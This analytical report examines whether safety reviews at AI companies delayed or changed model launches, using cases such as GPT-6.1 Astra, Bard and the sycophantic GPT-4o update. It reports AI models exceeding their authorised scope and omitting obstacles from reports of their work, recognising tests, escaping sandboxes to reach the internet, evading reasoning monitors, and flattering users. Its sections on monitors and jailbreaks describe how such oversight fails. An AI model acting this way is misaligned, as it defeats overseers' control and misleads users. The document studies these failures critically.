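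The Code covers more of the social scientists' field than SB 53 does. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and calls for measurable risk tiers for each. OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The Code focuses mainly on manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so even a complete set of tiers might not cover check-ins.

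The two regimes also protect staff who report concerns, within limits:

| | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act; under the Code, those who tell authorities about systemic risks |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Breaches of EU law, and systemic risks |
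| Internal arrangements | Large developers need an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported | Signatories tell staff about their protection policy every year |

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the check-ins psychologist, because her job has nothing to do with catastrophes. California's general whistleblower law or the EU's rules could protect her if she reports that the stored notes break privacy law, but she has to rely on her employer's goodwill if she reports only that a lawful feature is making people lonelier.

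### Staff who object

Several people who worked on AI safety left or lost their jobs in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk.

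Those two views are compatible, and together they show a limit of release decisions. Because reviewers judge one model at a time, they could correctly clear each model for years while the company moved towards one that nobody could make safe.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years, criticized the pace more directly. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down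 when necessary.

OpenAI's reply is true, given the new guidelines and the delays that summer, but it does not really address Robinson's criticism, because he blamed the culture more than any missing rule. He was well placed to judge, since the person who writes the safety report can see which tests the company finished and which it ran out of time for. But he is only one witness, and colleagues who stayed may see it differently.

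OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers the same month bears on whether dissent reports can work. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they stood. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only one side of the dispute. Whoever is right, staff who do not know what they can be fired for may write very mild dissent reports.

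Goryachev writes in a blog post about OpenAI's restructuring that the company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026. Her departure attracted much less attention than the departures of people who warned about human extinction.

In November, Axios reported that some staff doubted that unreleased models could be released safely. Such doubts are most useful at this stage because the company can still restrict or cancel a release. They do not prove that the models are dangerous, and colleagues with better information may not share them. Under OpenAI's November process, the review between staff use and public release would be the natural place to raise them. Someone judging that review later could ask for the written objections, the answers to them and the date of each.

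## Releases cancelled, delayed or restricted after review

Outsiders rarely get to see those written objections. They usually see only an announcement that a company has cancelled or postponed something over safety, which is one of the more flattering reasons for moving a launch. Four questions help to judge whether a review really changed the decision:

- Did the company have a release plan beforehand?
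- Did the finding come before the change of plan?
- Did the company name the finding as its reason?
- Could something else, such as cost, law or publicity, explain the change?

Suppose the check-ins launch moves from week eight to week ten. The marketing department's booking proves that the launch was planned for week eight, the psychologist's memo about the stored notes is dated two days before the postponement, and the product owner's message about the new date cites the memo. All three are good evidence that the memo caused the delay. But if the translators had finished only six of the eleven languages, the launch might have slipped anyway, and the team may have cited the memo because it was a more respectable excuse.

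The test also misses some of the best reviews. If the psychologist had persuaded the team in week one not to store notes, the launch date would not have changed and nobody would have announced anything.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but did not reliably stay within what the user had authorised or describe its work to the user well enough. Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's alignment tests.

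Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. For example, if an agent has to book a meeting room and finds the calendar locked, a lazy model gives up at once, while an overeager one uses a colleague's password. Training a model to persist can therefore make it more likely to ignore a limit it should respect.

The first three questions have clear answers here. OpenAI had a plan, its tests came before the cancellation, and it gave the results as its reason. But the cancellation could have several other explanations. The news came a day before President Trump and the Speaker of the House were due to meet AI executives, and shortly before OpenAI's developer conference. Altman had also recently joined calls for slower AI development, and a cancellation made that position more believable. However, *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which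 makes planned publicity less likely.

A lawsuit accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. This also gave each company a legal reason to stress the test results, to show that it had its own grounds for each delay.

A more practical explanation is that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. If the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, engineers could have done little to fix the model during that time, and an October launch would have been difficult even with milder findings. This doesn't undermine the findings, but they alone may not have delayed the launch.

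In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, two outside experts welcomed the decision but noted gaps in what OpenAI had made public. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

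### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. The original release was planned for October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two others from the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra.

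It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report on the new models. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This seems very similar to one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have accepted behavior in November that it had rejected in September. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the pass mark.

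GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may therefore hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Some early testers complained that the new models got stuck in loops or declared tasks finished too soon, Keverenge reports. OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping too soon is consistent with OpenAI having trained the models to be more careful about their limits, but it could have other causes.

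A smaller change to GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented than the cancellation. SecureBio, the biological-risk specialists who also work with Anthropic, tested the model before release and published the dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It delivers its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
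| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

OpenAI normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate software that blocks them. SecureBio switched to a version without that software and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

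The testers found the problem in four days, and the new version took another seven, so an outside review can take little more than a sprint when the testers already have a test to run. The change followed a finding from outside the developer. But versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the review strengthened a second line of defence and may not have changed what ordinary users would have seen. There is also no sign that it changed the launch date.

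### The safeguards required for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted the original GPT-6 Astra because of a test result and a written rule. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

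By September OpenAI had added several safeguards for the release:

- It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. The model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set of cyber tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.
- It added monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorisation, including when outside customers were using it.
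- It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen less disruptive safeguards. However, the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

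When we apply the four questions, the finding clearly came before the safeguards, and OpenAI named it as the reason. The evidence for an earlier planned release is weaker because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. We have to take its word that the release was late, and we can't calculate by how much. Twenty-seven days passed between the announcement on 7 August and the release on 3 September, but ordinary testing would have taken some of that time.

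Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. It is also the best example here of a threshold working as intended, because the security staff did not have to persuade anyone that the risk of hacking justified a delay.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also paused training twice that summer and autumn. News reports sometimes confused these pauses with delayed releases, but a company can pause training on one model while releasing another.

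The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

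The second pause began after an agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September. It was working on a search task and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not get online. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

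OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes other gaps that its own models found when acting as red teamers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI moved its training into an offline environment and resumed work on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause.

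Both pauses do well on the second and third questions, because each time OpenAI stopped work after an incident and gave the incident as its reason. But a reviewer who had predicted the break-in would have been more useful than one who investigated it afterward. The August announcement also came after the two-week pause had ended, so outsiders could not check the pause while it was happening.

The pauses' effect on releases is uncertain. OpenAI says the first pause covered some of Astra's training, which may have delayed the launch. The second pause did not stop the company from releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days after the incident. Those models were less powerful, so releasing them did not contradict the pause, but someone who heard only that OpenAI had "paused" would have been misled.

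### Anthropic's delays in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson described a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that Anthropic moved the next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also refers to a training delay.

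The disagreement matters because a delay to pre-training affects a model that nobody could have used for months. Amodei seems to have announced three separate measures:

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | To improve security and safeguards | At least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers fell short | Until they improve |
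| Full use of a frontier model by its own staff | More testing and stronger monitoring needed | Not stated |

A misuse classifier is software that checks conversations for forbidden uses, such as planning a cyberattack. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This finding concerns a safeguard rather than the model, and the remedy is fairly clear because engineers can improve a classifier and test it again.

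Anthropic gave its reason and said it had made the finding first. It also said the pause had delayed some launches but did not give their original dates, so the plan is again hard to check.

Other motives could also explain the pause. Amodei's essay argued for laws that would make companies pause training until they had adequate safeguards. A company that wants such a law benefits from showing that a pause is possible, and Amodei said he hoped to influence the rest of the industry by example. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares rose on the news. The rise suggests that a safety delay can cost a developer less than its product managers fear, but it doesn't prove a motive, since the company could not have been sure how investors would react.

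### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, four months before OpenAI's trouble with Astra, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Only selected technology and cybersecurity companies got access, which they could use to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. However, OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would use it to write disinformation.

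Anthropic named the model's hacking ability as its reason, and later events support the concern. It is harder to establish what Anthropic would have done without that concern. In March, *Fortune* had reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic accidentally left exposed. The draft proposed starting with a small group of customers because of the cyber risks, but also described the model as expensive to run. Restricting access could have saved scarce computing power as well as protecting the public.

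A restriction planned from the start may reflect a better review than a last-minute cancellation, because the company must have listened to its security staff early. But it scores worse on the first question, because we have no earlier plan for a general release to compare it with.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

The reviewers of these models were mostly engineers, security specialists and biologists. Psychologists commented much more on OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults.

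Altman announced the plan on 14 October 2025 and said it would start in December for users who had verified their age. On the same day, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on children. The council could advise, but OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions.

In December the company moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to get better at telling teenagers from adults. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the council discussed the plan with OpenAI in January and unanimously opposed it. Members worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to get access. One member warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

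The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's age-prediction software had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. This put a figure on the council's second concern, but there was no such figure for the first.

OpenAI kept the plan in January but postponed the launch again in early March, this time without a date, saying it wanted to concentrate on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that before deciding, it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is much the same thing the psychologist reviewing check-ins has been asking for.

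The council gave its advice in January, after OpenAI had moved the feature from December to the first quarter, so the advice cannot explain that delay. It could explain the decisions in March, and OpenAI's final reason closely matches one of the council's concerns. But OpenAI first gave a commercial reason, and the *Financial Times* reported that staff and investors were also uneasy. At the time, OpenAI was cutting back on side projects, and it announced the end of its Sora video app in the same week. The council probably had some influence, but the feature may already have been losing support.

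Opposing the feature may have been riskier for employees than for the outside advisers, who could object without risking a salary. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president for product policy in January after she criticised the plan. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

### Microsoft and emotion inference

Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference is an older case with a clearer connection to social science. Since 2015, the company had offered developers software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. In June 2022, it stopped offering the software to new customers of its face-analysis service and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It also withdrew features that guessed attributes such as gender and age.

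Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited a "lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'", privacy concerns, and the difficulty of applying the same inferences to different regions and groups of people. Psychologists had supplied much of the evidence. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of research on facial expressions, which found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

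This objection was stronger than a complaint that the software made too many mistakes. Engineers can reduce errors with more data, but recognizing angry faces more accurately won't solve the problem if the people making those faces often aren't angry.

Microsoft does well on the test because customers were already using the product, the research came before the withdrawal, and the company named the scientific problem as a reason. The main rival explanation is legal, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and emotion recognition was one of the uses under debate. Microsoft may also have given up little revenue. But it kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes surroundings to blind people, which suggests that it weighed particular uses and was not just abandoning an unprofitable product.

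It is a poor example of review before release, though, because the software had been on sale for more than six years. A psychologist could have raised at least some of these doubts in 2015, when scientists were already arguing about whether expressions reveal emotions.

### Do technical findings stop more releases?

In the table, the strength of evidence refers to whether review changed the release, not to whether the finding was correct.

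| Case | Finding | Discipline behind it | Effect on release | Length of delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authority and reported its work poorly | Alignment testing | Cancelled | About 2.5 to 7 weeks until a new flagship | Fairly strong, though a training pause may have contributed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Model rarely refused some biological requests | Biosecurity | Changed before launch | None known | Strong for the change, weak for any effect on users |
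| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability | Cybersecurity | Delayed, then restricted | Unknown; 27 days from finding to release | Moderate, with no earlier launch date |
| OpenAI's August pause | Models broke into other companies' systems | Security | Possibly delayed Astra | Two weeks of training; longer for the largest run | Strong for training, weak for releases |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agent reached the internet | Security | None confirmed | 11 days of training and testing | Strong for training, weak for releases |
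| Anthropic's November delays | Misuse classifiers fell short | Misuse testing | General releases paused | Open-ended; at least six weeks for pre-training | Moderate, with launch dates unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Advanced hacking ability | Cybersecurity | Restricted to chosen companies | Open-ended | Moderate, as the restriction may always have been planned |
| ChatGPT adult mode | Risk of dependence and access by minors | Psychology and policy | Postponed, then shelved | Indefinite | Weak to moderate, with several commercial reasons |
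| Microsoft emotion inference | Faces are poor evidence of emotions | Psychology, ethics and privacy | Withdrawn after release | Not applicable | Fairly strong, but years late |

Seven of the nine cases rest on technical or biological findings and two on social ones. Five of the seven come from one company in one year, and the count leaves out findings that changed nothing, so these cases do not establish that technical findings are three or four times as likely as social ones to stop a release.

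Suppose that a company's technical testers report 200 serious problems in a year, and ten of them stop a release. Its psychologists and sociologists report 20, and one stops a release. The public would hear about ten technical cases and one social case, although both kinds of finding had the same 5 per cent chance of stopping a release. No developer publishes the figures needed to calculate these rates.

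Companies also choose which cases to publicise. If a company announces that a model is too good at hacking to release, customers may infer that the model is very capable. Disclosing that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier has no such benefit and might encourage a lawsuit. Legal advice is usually confidential, so a lawyer could stop many features without any of them appearing in a table like this one. Microsoft has said that it refused some uses of its technology, but outsiders can't tell how many of those refusals social scientists prompted.

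There are still good reasons to think the gap is real for flagship models. Developers have written thresholds for hacking and biological weapons but not for loneliness, and a technical test can produce a result in days. Jain could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor on the same tests, while the well-being council had no earlier version of adult mode for comparison. The research OpenAI eventually said it wanted did not yet exist.

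Social findings also seem to need outside pressure before companies act on them. Investors were uneasy about adult mode, and Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition while European legislators were debating it. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for teenagers only after bereaved parents had sued. Companies faced outside pressure in the technical cases too, most obviously after the Hugging Face break-in, but the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests of a model not yet released to the public.

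For ordinary features such as check-ins, the public evidence is too limited to show which discipline has more influence. A company could find out from its own records by listing every serious finding, the discipline of the person who made it, and what happened to the launch. The list would need to include objections that a team accepted in the first week, or reviewers who persuaded people early would appear to have had no influence.

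## Releases that went ahead despite warnings

A company's list of serious findings would also include those that did not stop it from launching. A few of these cases have become public, usually because something went wrong after the launch or employees talked to journalists.

A warning can get lost in several ways, and check-ins could suffer any of them:

- *Not measured.* The psychologist worries about loneliness, but the company has no test for it.
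- *Not heard.* Her memo reaches the product manager but not the executive who signs the release decision.
- *Outweighed.* The executive reads the memo and decides that the higher return rate matters more.
- *Bypassed.* The team starts the A/B test before she has seen the feature.

It is worth finding out which of these happened, because a new loneliness test won't help if the executive never gets the memo.

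### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

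| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Automated tests look good and users in a small A/B test like the update. Some expert testers feel that its behaviour is slightly off. OpenAI decides to launch. |
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete. |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch early use and feedback. By Sunday the problem is clear, and late that night they change the model's standing instructions to reduce it. |
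| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account. |

The testers were experienced model designers who talked to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its researchers' work on emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a chatbot that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass them.

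The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. That November, *The New York Times* reported that users of the new version were also more likely to come back each day, the same measure the check-ins team uses.

OpenAI writes that it had to choose between good metrics and "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that choosing the metrics was "the wrong call". The decision-makers knew about the testers' warning but overrode it, which was easy to do because nobody had measured sycophancy. With a measurement, a tester could have pointed out, for example, that the new model agreed with users' false statements twice as often as the old one, which would have been much harder to dismiss than a feeling.

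OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release looks worse now than it did then. Only some of the testers had doubts, and they had not identified the problem. OpenAI also noticed its mistake within three days of the first rollout. However, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 of them was in a crisis, 50,000 people in crisis might have asked an unusually agreeable chatbot for advice.

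OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those only in a longer account a few days later. Someone investigating a failed launch should therefore ask specifically whether anyone had objected, because a company can truthfully explain what went wrong with a model without mentioning objections.

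### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised a number of changes in its longer account. The evidence that it followed through is uneven.

| Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | The safety report for GPT-5, in August 2025, gave a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI announced a "warmer" GPT-5 personality that same month and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy |
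| Treat problems with behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as launch-blocking | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind |
| Block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good | No clear public example |
| Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Unclear |

The first two entries are good signs, though they cover only a few releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because dropping a flagship model is expensive. But the company had test scores to support that decision.

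The fourth promise is the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI may have held back several updates that its testers disliked and never disclosed it. The closest known example is adult mode, which OpenAI shelved after the council opposed it, but OpenAI also had other reasons to shelve the feature and had no favourable A/B test to overrule.

In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such later criticism does not show whether OpenAI's reviewers gave warnings before the release. They might have missed the failures, reported them and been overruled, or judged the product by a different standard.

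OpenAI also said it could not predict every problem and that real-world use would help it spot subtle ones. Spotting them depends on having enough people to look for them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

### Google's Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by Communications Today. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red".

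Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes how this changed the standard for a launch. Google gave products readiness scores in several categories. That December, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her staff that child safety would still need a score of 100 per cent. Fairness would normally need 99, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might now be enough.

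Google asked employees to try its new chatbot, Bard, before the launch. One found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Google's chatbot, Bard. Two people familiar with the process told *The New York Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

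Gennai disputed this account. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She also said that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google told Business Insider that it was pleased with Bard's early reception and that commentators recognised its cautious approach to the release (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023). Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

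The two accounts are compatible, because Gennai could have added risks to the report and also removed the recommendation. Her reply to the newspaper explains why she thought a recommendation did not belong there. If she did both, the senior leaders had a longer list of risks but may not have known that the two people who had examined Bard most closely wanted to stop it. They could not have learned this from the list alone, since every product has a list of risks.

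The leaders therefore probably did not hear the reviewers' recommendation, at least in its original form. They must have known that many employees had doubts, but they gave other considerations more weight. A company could avoid such a dispute over editing by having reviewers sign their recommendation and letting a manager attach a reply but not change what the reviewers wrote.

Under Gennai's rule, calling a launch an experiment took away the reviewers' right to decide whether it should happen, although strangers would use the product either way. The check-ins team could also call its week-five A/B test an experiment.

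### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing without approval. Its joint safety board with OpenAI already existed by then. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the GPT-4 test in India, and the users did not know they were talking to a new model. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

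The board generally had trouble getting accurate information about approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman told directors that winter that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that the committee had approved only one.

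Microsoft at first denied that the test had taken place, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. According to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), the company changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters pursued the story. Because Microsoft began by denying the test, its public replies don't explain why the team went ahead without the board.

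Microsoft bypassed this warning by letting the model reach users before the review it used for other launches. It also missed a chance to learn from those users. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about the chatbot, and that Microsoft did not initially reveal the test in India or what it might have learned there.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023, even though its own ethicists had written that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Business Standard summarised. Microsoft had to limit the chatbot's replies after it gave inaccurate and biased ones.

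Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for speed in an internal email soon afterwards. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, replied to the criticism that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

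Schillace was right that Microsoft could fix some problems later, and it shortened Bing's conversations within days. His argument is weaker for irreversible harm. His prediction that launching early would bring a lasting lead also did not come true in this case, since Bing was among the first search engines with a chatbot and did not overtake Google.

### Two employees' warnings at OpenAI in 2026

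A more recent case concerns security, where a reviewer might expect to have the most influence. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* story that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

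The executives seem to have understood the employees' warning and given a reason why other concerns outweighed it, though the headline says that OpenAI ignored the employees. The story also reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company initially dismissed. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

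A release date caused this harm only indirectly, by setting the pace of the tests, and the monitoring the employees wanted might not have stopped the attacks. Still, their emails show that a deadline can lead a company to overrule engineers as well as psychologists.

### Warnings that turn out wrong

These cases are a poor guide to how often reviewers are right, because warnings rarely make the news when no harm follows. Suppose reviewers object to 40 launches in a year, the company goes ahead with all of them, and four cause serious harm. The public reads only about the four launches where the reviewers were right, while the product managers remember the 36 that caused no serious harm.

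Those 36 warnings were not necessarily mistakes. If a reviewer says that a launch has a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm, and she is a good judge of risk, nine out of ten such launches should turn out fine. A better test of her judgement is to compare them with launches she did not object to:

| | Launches | Caused serious harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers objected | 40 | 4 | 10% |
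| Reviewers did not object | 200 | 2 | 1% |

If 10 per cent of launches that drew an objection caused harm, compared with 1 per cent of those that did not, the risk was ten times higher when someone objected, so objections are worth listening to. If both rates were 10 per cent, objections would not help the company identify risky launches.

A warning can be worth acting on even when it will probably prove wrong. If a delay would prevent the harm, it pays for itself when:

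chance of harm × cost of harm > cost of delay

If a delay costs $200,000 and a serious harm costs $5 million, the company should delay whenever the chance of harm is above 4 per cent. Delaying all 40 launches would cost $8 million and avoid $20 million of harm. If the fixes worked only half the time, delaying would still avoid $10 million of harm, more than the $8 million it cost. Agreeing on the cost of harm is the hard part, because a company that counts only lawsuits and lost customers may put the cost of making users lonelier at close to zero.

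OpenAI could compare its expert testers' reactions across releases, since it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt that something was slightly off about all five, their doubts in April 2025 were very weak evidence of a problem, but if they had felt it only that once, the company should have stopped the release. OpenAI's account doesn't include testers' reactions to the earlier updates.

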